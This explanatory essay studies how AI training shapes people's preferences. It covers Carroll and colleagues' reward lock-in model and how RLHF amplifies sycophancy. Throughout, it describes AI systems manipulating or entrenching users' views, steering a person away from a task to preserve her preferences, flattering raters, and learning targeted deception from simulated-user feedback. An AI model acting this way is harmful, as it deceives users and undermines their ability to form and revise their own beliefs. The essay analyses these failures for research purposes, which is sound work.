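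Some of the other proposed constraints might rule out the soothing assistant. Epistemic integrity requires that the system not increase the factual errors in the beliefs a person's preferences depend on. The assistant would break this rule if it soothed Alice by telling her that fast food is harmless, but not if it got her to mind less without telling her anything false. Inner coherence, which limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, may even favour soothing, since Alice's craving and her concern for her health stop conflicting once the concern has gone.

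Bounded influence looks more promising. It limits how far a person's expected preferences with the system can differ from her expected preferences under some baseline, both at each step and in total. If Alice would otherwise have stayed worried, soothing her counts as a large shift. But the cap applies equally to a dietitian's good advice, because it limits the size of a change whatever its direction. It can also miss entrenchment, because it compares only expected preferences. Suppose a man left alone would have been equally likely to become more or less religious by the same amount, but a chatbot keeps him exactly where he is. His expected position is the same in both cases, so the measured influence is zero, even though the chatbot has removed any chance of his changing his mind. A measure that compared the full distribution of possible outcomes would detect the difference.

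Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the constraints don't fully determine the target without a further commitment about which changes count as improvements. They leave the measures and tolerances open, and they grant that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for cases where a person's existing course already reflects addiction or discrimination.

### What makes a change of values legitimate

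In a version of Alice's story with one detail changed, her doctor has found nothing wrong with her diet, and constant anxiety about food is making her ill. The assistant eases the anxiety, and she relaxes, orders the occasional pizza, and ends up glad. Most people would call this good care, even though the initial Alice would have been as horrified as in the original story and the later Alice is just as glad. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make an objectionable influence look desirable. The formal structure may therefore not be enough to determine which influences are acceptable.

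In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that values are malleable, that some changes of value are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. Legitimacy, in her sense, depends on how the change came about, not on whether the new values are good. She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens attentively for weeks until he comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. She ends up with the same taste as Daniel, but almost everybody will see something wrong in her case. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it at any point, while the cult had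 undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case falls between the two, because Finley's enthusiasm grew out of videos that a recommender system kept showing. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to find anything either, and such systems can encourage compulsive use.

Soothed Alice's case is close to Finley's, and arguably closer to Elsa's. She never set out to care less about her health, and she didn't know that the assistant tended to calm her. Her case is also a problem for Ammann's test, because her first request was an attempt to bind her later self, and an assistant that honoured it would take away her ability to change course. It is unclear whether she was directing her own life when she asked for the restriction or when she asked to lift it. Parenting raises a similar difficulty, since parents shape their children's values for years before the children can direct anything,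 and few people think all of that is illegitimate. Ammann offers the account as a starting point, and lists parenting and education among the cases it still has to cover.

Her view is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Critics of RLHF entrenchment charge that it prevents legitimate ones. To support this charge, a critic has to show only that Joan might have reconsidered by a process she was directing herself, and that the chatbot made this less likely without giving her a good reason. The critic doesn't need to know where reflection would have taken Joan, or even whether it would have taken her to a single place. But if only the process is judged, Joan may reconsider legitimately and still come to a worse view of her friend than the one she began with. Critics who want preferences improved, and not merely left open to revision,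 still need one of the older standards to determine which view is worse.

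## What follows from optimising preferences recorded at one time

Joan's click stays in the dataset even if she later changes her mind about her friend, and a system that learned from it may go on talking to her for months. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of how people are affected when a system optimises their preferences. In some of their examples, serving the recorded preferences stops those preferences from changing, while in others it changes the person.

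### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the chances of moving from one state to the next, and a single reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

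$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a state of mind the person could be in, and $R_\theta$ contains the scores they would give in that state of mind. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the person's next state of mind. An action can therefore change the state of mind of the person scoring it, and that person can score the same action differently at different times.

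The model leaves open whose scores should count, so a developer has to choose. Over $H$ steps, three of the choices are

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

If an assistant talks with Joan from January to December, the initial-reward objective scores every reply by what she wanted in January. The real-time objective scores each reply by what she wants when she receives it, and the final-reward objective scores the whole year by what she wants in December. Even if the developer treats Joan's state of mind as part of the world, they still have to choose which time's preferences to use for scoring each reply.

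### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob, the man whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows how far apart these objectives can be. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and the content at −100. Conspiracist Bob scores doing nothing at −100 and the content at 100. Each Bob would apply his scores to every step, including those at which he has become the other Bob. Over five steps the totals are:

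| Bob at the start | What the system does | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Always shows the content | −500 | 300 | 500 |
| Ordinary | Does nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Conspiracy theorist | Always shows the content | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Conspiracy theorist | Does nothing | −500 | −60 | 50 |

If Bob starts out ordinary, the real-time objective favours converting him. The first piece of content loses 100 points, but the converted Bob then awards 100 for each of the next four. Converting him raises the total score whenever there are at least three steps. Under the final-reward objective, it raises the score even with one step, because the content is scored by Bob's preferences at the end, when he no longer hates it.

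Only the initial-reward objective protects ordinary Bob, because it leaves out any preferences he might develop later. The same omission is a problem if the developer records his preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist. The best policy under this objective is then to show him the content at every step, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist, though he would return to his ordinary self after one step without it. Carroll and colleagues add a small chance that Bob changes his mind anyway. He would now score another video at −100, but the system still uses the recorded scores, which are 100 for a video and −100 for leaving him alone. It therefore shows him a video, and he becomes a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

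The name "reward lock-in" is adapted from "value lock-in", which other writers use for whole societies. Here it describes one person whom a system unnaturally keeps in one state of mind, so it is a kind of entrenchment and needn't be lock-in in the extreme sense. Bob's case fits the definition of entrenchment closely, because he would revise his view at once without the system but hardly ever does with it, and more conspiracy videos are not good evidence.

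The system's reward does not depend on Bob's beliefs in themselves. The recorded scores give a video 100 whatever he now thinks, and he relapses only because the content he likes as a conspiracist also makes him one again. In another of the paper's examples, based on a cooking game, the system directly increases its reward by preventing a change of mind. A person and a robot make soup together, and the person comes to prefer whichever job she has just done. At first, apart from the team's score, she cares only about delivering plates of soup. If she puts an onion in a pot even once, she will begin to enjoy onions and deliver fewer plates, which counts as a loss by her initial preferences. A robot that optimises those preferences will block her way to the pot, even when the onion would have earned the team points.

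### Charlie's chatbot and the trouble with new data

The case of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned from his preferences at the outset, is closer to ordinary chatbot use. Imagine that he believes his friends invite him out only from pity, and he likes replies that assume this is true. His personal reward model gives a low score to any reply that asks how he knows. If he begins to doubt his belief in the twentieth session, a chatbot optimised against that reward model will tend to reassure him that he was right. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a system does only what the person would have rated highly when the developer recorded the ratings, which can hinder changes the person needs. This is a particular problem in therapy, because people go there to change. But they give no payoffs for Charlie, and how strongly the chatbot would reinforce his old belief depends on how much its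 replies affect him.

Carroll and colleagues warn that recording Charlie's preferences again may not solve the problem, because a person already locked in may repeat the preference that the system has been sustaining. In one version in their appendix, the system replans at every step using the person's current preferences. It leaves ordinary Bob alone but keeps showing conspiracist Bob the content he asks for. Fresh data help only after Bob has changed his mind, when they stop the system from steering him back to his earlier views.

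How often the developer collects new data can matter a lot. Suppose that, despite the videos, Bob comes to his senses in one week out of twenty and relapses the next week if the videos continue. If the developer records his preferences weekly, the videos stop after the first such week, which comes after about 20 weeks on average. If the developer records them every ten weeks, a recording has to fall in one of those weeks, which takes about 200 weeks on average. If the videos work so well that he never has such a week, recording his preferences more often won't help. Retraining on a whole population's views is more complicated.

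### What the argument assumes

To get from Bob to real people, the argument for reward lock-in needs four premises.

1. The scores that guide the system continue to reflect the person's earlier preferences after the person has changed.
2. Those earlier preferences favour the same treatment even for someone who has changed their mind.
3. The treatment they favour tends to keep the person as they were.
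4. The person would have been more likely to change without the system.

The first premise holds for a personal reward model between updates, but it is doubtful for a model trained on pooled comparisons. That model may favour agreement with whatever the user now says. If it does, and Joan writes in June that she treated her friend unfairly, it won't favour replies that defend what she thought in January.

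The second premise is easy to miss because Bob's payoffs already assume it. Conspiracist Bob wants the content even for a future Bob who has stopped believing in conspiracies. Some people do feel this way about their deepest commitments, such as a believer who hopes someone would argue her back into her faith if she lapsed. But on most subjects we want an adviser to follow our latest opinion, and a dataset that included people who had changed their minds could record that wish. Carroll and colleagues defend their numbers as plausible answers from someone asked to value every possible case. They offer the examples as proof that such failures can occur, but the examples don't show how often they do.

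The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on the case. Bob recovers after a single step on his own. People give up grudges fairly often but rarely give up a political allegiance.

The third premise is false in another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. The best policy by his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there. This policy fully satisfies the recorded preferences, but it also changes them, so that he scores every further step at −10, and the example could be altered to make that score arbitrarily low.

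A smaller example works the same way. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to drink two by making him worried enough to aim for three. He then drinks the amount he first wanted but rates the outcome −5, because he is anxious and still short of his new target.

Derek and the water drinker want something to happen in their lives, and bringing it about changes them, whereas Bob and Charlie want the system to give them more of what sustains their present view. Optimising initial preferences therefore entrenches people most readily when they like being affirmed, as Joan did on the night of the quarrel. It may instead change people when they ask for help to become a poet or run a marathon.

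### Where ordinary RLHF fits

The paper that introduced reward lock-in also contains the most serious objection to blaming RLHF for it. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard procedure to the final-reward and myopic objectives, and not to the initial-reward one. If each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, the rater judges the answer only after reading all of it, much as December's Joan judges the year. The model can then earn reward by winning the rater over through flattery, a confident tone or leaving things out. If each reply counts as a step, training looks only one step ahead, which makes it myopic:

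$$U_{\text{myopic}} = R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

On both readings, the main danger is that the model will influence people's opinions, and nothing in the objective protects the opinions they already held. The person the model has an incentive to influence is often a rater whom the user will never meet. Kanwal and Tran similarly describe RLHF as giving authority to judgements that people make after an interaction.

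But the myopic objective also entrenches conspiracist Bob, compared with having no system. In the paper's list of best policies, it leaves ordinary Bob alone and shows conspiracist Bob more content, because that is what each wants at the moment. It never pushes him back to his old view once he has changed his mind, but until then it keeps showing him content that sustains that view. A chatbot that agrees with its users behaves similarly. If Joan changes her mind in June, it won't defend the opinion she held in January, but by agreeing with her in January it makes that change less likely. The objection therefore applies to the forced return, which is the most alarming part of reward lock-in, but not to the reinforcement of current views, which matters most for everyday use.

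Carroll and colleagues admit that all these comparisons rest on idealised assumptions, including that the system can tell the person's state of mind from the context. Without those assumptions, the reward model learns a blend of many people's judgements at many moments, which Carroll and colleagues treat as one fixed reward function with authority over everyone. Optimising it could also keep people's views from changing, but by holding them near a composite opinion that may not be anyone's.

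### Multi-turn training in 2025 and 2026

The closest match to reward lock-in is a system trained over long interactions against a fixed reward model. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues described this as a plausible way to train language models over long conversations. Researchers have since published a good deal of work on such training, but most of it holds a task fixed for the length of a conversation, rather than a person's opinions.

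Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argued in *CollabLLM* that established RLHF mainly rewards single replies, which encourages models to answer at once when they should ask what the user means. They instead scored each reply by what it led to later in the conversation, using another language model to play the user. In one comparison, they varied how far ahead they looked, from one to three turns. The simulated user had an underlying goal, such as producing an article, and part of the score measured how closely the result matched a real article chosen beforehand. If the simulated user had switched to a different article halfway through, the score would have been lower.

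That preference is recorded at one time, but it is harmless, and the horizon is a few turns. In a study with 201 online workers, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. It was also less inclined to go along with people. The workers described the comparison models as passively agreeing, and said the trained model asked questions and made suggestions. Longer training against a fixed goal doesn't have to make a model sycophantic, at least when the goal is to finish a document.

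Later projects train over whole conversations in similar ways. One reward scheme in *UserRL* (2025) gives each turn credit for the discounted rewards that follow it, so a question still gets credit if it leads to a reward three turns later. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user, freezes it, and then trains an assistant through repeated conversations with it, rewarding the assistant for completing tasks. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes experiments that hold the task and reward fixed and vary only how much of the user's reply reaches the assistant.

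Developers of simulated users often reward them for staying the same. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) makes following a given intention closely one of two requirements for a good simulator. The reward in *MUSE* (2026) depends on a target profile that the simulated user has to match throughout the dialogue. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards simulated people for remaining true to an assigned identity. This is sensible if the aim is to stop a simulated accountant from turning into a nurse halfway through. But a therapy chatbot trained on a Charlie built this way would never see him change his mind, so it couldn't learn to head off his doubts, as the cooking robot heads off the onion, or to help him think them through.

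In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an exception, a simulator whose users' intentions develop during a conversation. They used it to build a marketing benchmark that tests persuasion as well as the quality of replies, and found that better replies did not necessarily produce more sales. A developer could use such a simulator to train a chatbot to respond well when users change their minds, or to train it to change users' minds. The second use is a worry because, in the experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), training on simulated users' approval led to harmful behaviour targeted at particular users.

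Charlie's case also depends on a personal reward model, which remains difficult to build. In August 2025, *PersRM-R1* (2025) reported that fitting models to individuals had received little attention. The main obstacle, according to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), is that a reward model normally needs far more comparisons than one person can supply. The paper proposes learning a starting point that adapts quickly to a new user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models that judged personalised replies reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper left user-specific reward models to future work. A model that predicts Charlie's tastes this poorly could not easily hold him to them, though it might still learn something as simple as his liking for agreement.

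Memory is an easier way to carry old preferences forward. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores users' preferences and retrieves them in later sessions. One test measured whether the system still followed them in a second session with users' complaints switched off. The preferences were about things like length, bullet points and language, so remembering them is mostly a convenience. The same design would be riskier if it stored that Charlie likes people to agree when he says his friends pity him.

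None of these projects combines a fixed record of one person's views with training over months of conversation. AI companies publish too little about their training to rule out that some of them do this, but the public evidence suggests that the full version of Bob's problem is still uncommon. Multi-turn training against a fixed task, though, is now a familiar research method.

### Longer horizons and live feedback

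A developer could avoid a fixed record by training on people's reactions as they occur. Carroll and colleagues point out that if users rated every reply and the developer maximised the total over a conversation, the objective would resemble real-time reward. They analyse a simplified setting in which a person can change from one set of preferences to another but can't change back. They prove that if the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than the best possible without it, then over a long enough horizon the best policy is to cause the change. Bob gives a score of 100 per step after conversion and 10 before, so a system optimising over a long enough horizon would convert him.

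Optimising these scores can even lead the system to do something the person opposes both before and after it changes them. In one example, a person scores being left alone at 5 and interference at 0. Interference moves them into a state in which they would score being left alone at 25 and further interference at 20. They prefer being left alone in both states, but the real-time objective favours interfering until the last step, because repeated interference earns 20 a step after the first, while always leaving them alone earns only 5 a step.

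Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem in general. Clickbait attracts clicks but later erodes trust, so only a system optimised over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards deployed at Pinterest that reflect later engagement, including whether people take up uses beyond their established interests. Such a reward discourages the system from keeping people as they are, but it also encourages the system to give them new habits. It is also not always clear how far ahead a system is optimising. If a recommender chooses one video at a time by its predicted effect on the whole session, and the developer keeps retraining it on the results, it can in theory approach the policy that long-horizon training would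 find.

### The remaining objectives

If scoring by the person's first, current or last preferences can go wrong, a developer might look for a better objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight, and the table gives the best policy under each for a Bob who starts out ordinary and for Derek.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Ordinary Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
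| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Show the content, given at least three steps | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Show the content | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
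| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Those of every possible self, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The final-reward result for Derek follows from the definition, although it looks odd. If the assistant lets him go at the last moment, he recovers his ambition in time to look back with approval on the years of poetry he hated at the time.

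Natural-shifts reward is the most direct attempt to prevent lock-in. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing:

$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, this objective lets the system show him one more video, because he would still have been a conspiracy theorist at the first step, and the system then leaves him alone. But if the system recalculates at every step from Bob's current state, every step counts as the first, so it keeps showing him videos. The objective also gives the wrong result for Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system pushes him into the life he hates. And it gives the system no credit for helping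 someone reach better preferences than they would have reached alone.

Under constrained real-time reward, the AI may not cause any departure from the natural course of the person's preferences. It leaves both Bob and Derek alone, but in most of the examples it can only do nothing. Under privileged reward, which includes coherent extrapolated volition, an AI that serves even the right preferences can change the person who holds them, as happened with Derek.

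ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, takes its name from Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every state of mind the person could be in would score it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total by the scores of $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for any of these selves without making it worse for another. This does permit some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook and the teacher that Taylor might become each prefer their own career, but both of them, and Taylor now, agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

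Agreement of this kind is rare. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same payoffs as Bob's. Diana is scrolling on the couch, too tired to want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, but ParetoUD gives the same result as it does for Bob, so the trainer leaves her on the couch. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for this and expect it would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is very conservative.

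They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. This conclusion is supported by small examples, which don't prove that every possible objective must fail. But the examples already assume that the developer knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, so better data alone would not solve the problem. Caution also has a downside for people whose views are already entrenched. Bob recovers when the system leaves him alone, but Charlie might go on believing for years that his friends pity him. If Charlie, while he believes this, would rather hear nothing than be asked about it, ParetoUD gives him a veto, so the chatbot isn't allowed to ask.

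## Why people reward agreement and how training amplifies it

Carroll and colleagues invented Bob and Charlie as people who like whatever confirms their views. The effect of ordinary training on people's views depends on which answers real people pick and how far the model moves in response. In most of the published data, people lean only slightly towards answers that agree with the user, and they also lean towards accurate answers, but training can still turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in the model.

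### What raters and users pick

Joan might click on the agreeing answer because it is right, since her friend may well have behaved selfishly. She might also click on it because it is kinder on a bad evening, or because it reads well and she has no way to check it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when somebody else judges the answers, a rater who shares the user's mistake will choose the answer that repeats it, without meaning to please anyone. They conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

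The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features. On pairs not used to fit it, the model was right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that a person would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

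If users are usually right, a preference for agreement is mostly a preference for correct answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was sound and how far each answer agreed with it. In two checks, the model's verdicts matched human ones on about 92 per cent of examples. The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves, to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers, and to Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the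 less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Sound factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Mistaken moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple account, that raters like flattery and models learn it from them, is too broad. That fits the top two rows. The bottom two are more worrying for Joan, whose quarrel is an interpersonal matter on which people could disagree. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation most strongly when the user was wrong about such a matter, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly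 disfavoured validation in that case. The voters were real users, so the difference fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so this contrast can't show whether the conjecture is right.

People favoured validation more when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement, so the reward for agreeing is greatest with the users who are least likely to look for objections. Training can also reward agreement too broadly even if every rater judges well. When a dataset is full of sound claims, raters choose agreement because the user is right, but the reward model may learn only that agreement scores highly and then reward agreeing with users who are wrong.

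### How a small majority becomes a habit

The RLHF objective pays the language model for reward and charges it for moving away from its starting point. Suppose again that Joan's message has only two possible answers, an agreeing one with score $r_1$ and a questioning one with score $r_2$. The model gives them with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the starting model gave them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. Training then maximises

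$$\pi_1 r_1 + \pi_2 r_2 - \beta\left(\pi_1 \log\frac{\pi_1}{q_1} + \pi_2 \log\frac{\pi_2}{q_2}\right)$$

Now shift a sliver of probability from the questioning answer to the agreeing one. For each unit shifted, the expected reward changes by $r_1 - r_2$, and the penalty changes by $\beta$ times the difference between the two logarithms. At the best possible policy no such shift can help, so the two changes must be equal:

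$$r_1 - r_2 = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_1}{q_1} - \log\frac{\pi_2}{q_2}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{q_1}{q_2}\, e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

The same reasoning applies to any pair of answers, however many there are, which is why training multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose six raters in ten prefer the agreeing answer and the model starts out agreeing half the time. Training with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$ then raises agreement to 98 per cent. The raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a score gap of about 0.405. Dividing this by $\beta$ gives 4.05, and the final odds are $e^{4.05}$, or 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58 to 1. Moving from 50 to 98 per cent raises the expected reward by about 0.20 and adds a penalty of only 0.06. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty for the same move would be about 0.61, more than the gain in reward,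 so the model stops at 60 per cent.

The table gives the trained model's rate of agreement for other majorities, always starting from an even split. The three penalty weights come from the experiments in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
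| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 56% | 56% | 62% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

The 56 per cent row corresponds roughly to the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. If most raters prefer to see Joan challenged, as in the top row, the same arithmetic makes the model challenge her almost every time, so the procedure has no built-in bias towards agreement. Optimisation exaggerates whichever preference is in the majority. Xiao and colleagues note that with no penalty, a 51 per cent majority is enough to make the model always give the majority's preferred answer. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but vanish.

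The example assumes a starting model that agrees half the time, a reward model that has learned the raters' split exactly, and training that reaches the optimum. If the starting model instead agrees with people like Joan only 1 per cent of the time, training with the same raters and the same $\beta$ of 0.1 raises that to about 37 per cent. If it starts at one in ten thousand, it ends at 0.6 per cent. A model that is already sure of a fact is therefore hard to train into flattering users about it, but few models start out sure of who was in the wrong between two friends. Developers can also stop training early, which leaves the model closer to where it began. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

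The 60 per cent preference for agreement could mean that every rater slightly prefers it, or that six in ten strongly prefer it and four in ten strongly dislike it. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same reward gap in both cases, and 98 per cent of the time the trained model then gives the four in ten the answer they dislike.

### When optimisation raises agreement and when it lowers it

Real prompts have countless possible answers, some agreeing and some not, with scores that overlap. Shapira and colleagues worked out the general condition under which training increases agreement. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's belief and 0 for one that doesn't. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one), the change in the rate of agreement on a prompt is

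$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where the covariance on the right, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers have a larger $e^{r/\beta}$ on average than the others. Under light optimisation this amounts to comparing average scores, so agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average. Under heavy optimisation the very best answers dominate, and the direction can reverse.

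Suppose half the starting model's answers to Joan question her, and all of these score 0. Of the agreeing answers, nine in ten are lazy and score −0.2, while one in ten is warm and eloquent and scores 0.8. The average agreeing answer scores −0.1, less than an answer that questions her, so a developer who looked only at average scores would expect training to reduce agreement. With $\beta = 1$ it does, but only from 50 to 49 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model almost always gives a warm, eloquent answer, and it agrees more than 99 per cent of the time.

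Counting how often raters prefer agreement can also mislead, because near-unanimous rejection of agreement in a few comparisons can outweigh mild majorities for it in many others. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can make training favour one kind over the other, and under light optimisation the effect depends on the average log-odds across those comparisons. If raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine such comparisons and reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the majority has favoured agreement nine times out of ten, but the average log-odds favour correction.

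Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a false belief to each, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. They then increased the optimisation pressure by sampling several answers from a model and keeping the highest-scoring one, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. Taking more samples made the chosen answer more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest.

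These reward models favoured truthful answers on most prompts, at least when the question had a correct answer. This also explains why, in a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, optimising answers against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. That reward model picked out more truthful answers when the researchers put an explicit request for truthfulness before the conversation it scored, so it had not been making full use of what it could detect.

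Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the two-answer example it would be 0.405, which exactly cancels the gap. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and it applies only to beliefs that someone has marked as false. It therefore wouldn't cover a case like Joan's friendship, where no one knows the correct answer.

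### Preference training tested on the people who supplied the data

Kirk led the collection of PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. For the follow-up, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on those ratings and, two years after the ratings were made, brought back 530 of the same people to try them. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which had already had Meta's own preference training. The second was the same model fine-tuned with DPO on everyone's ratings together. The third also learned a small set of numbers for each person, and the fourth was given a written description of the user instead of extra training.

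People preferred the fine-tuned models to the original Llama, rating the personalised one 5.8 points higher and the pooled one 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale. The written description lowered ratings by 3.6 points, largely because it led to shorter answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI judge scored the two fine-tuned models together half a point higher than the others for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for seeking a relationship with the user, and 0.46 higher for giving specific answers. It scored them slightly lower for taking clear positions.

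Kirk and colleagues then estimated how each trait related to ratings, holding the other traits and answer length constant. An extra point of specificity went with 4.9 more rating points, and an extra point of sycophancy with 2.3. If we multiply these by the changes that fine-tuning produced, specificity would account for about two points of the fine-tuned models' advantage and sycophancy for about one. These estimates are rough because they rely on correlations. But they suggest that most of what people liked had nothing to do with flattery, and that training increased flattery along with the other things they liked.

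The experiment provides little evidence about whether people's opinions on divisive questions stayed the same over the two-year gap. When shown their own statements from 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent of participants agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences, which could suggest that outdated training targets are less of a worry. But the personalised model scored only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, and most of the lasting benefit came from things that nearly everyone likes, such as longer and more concrete answers.

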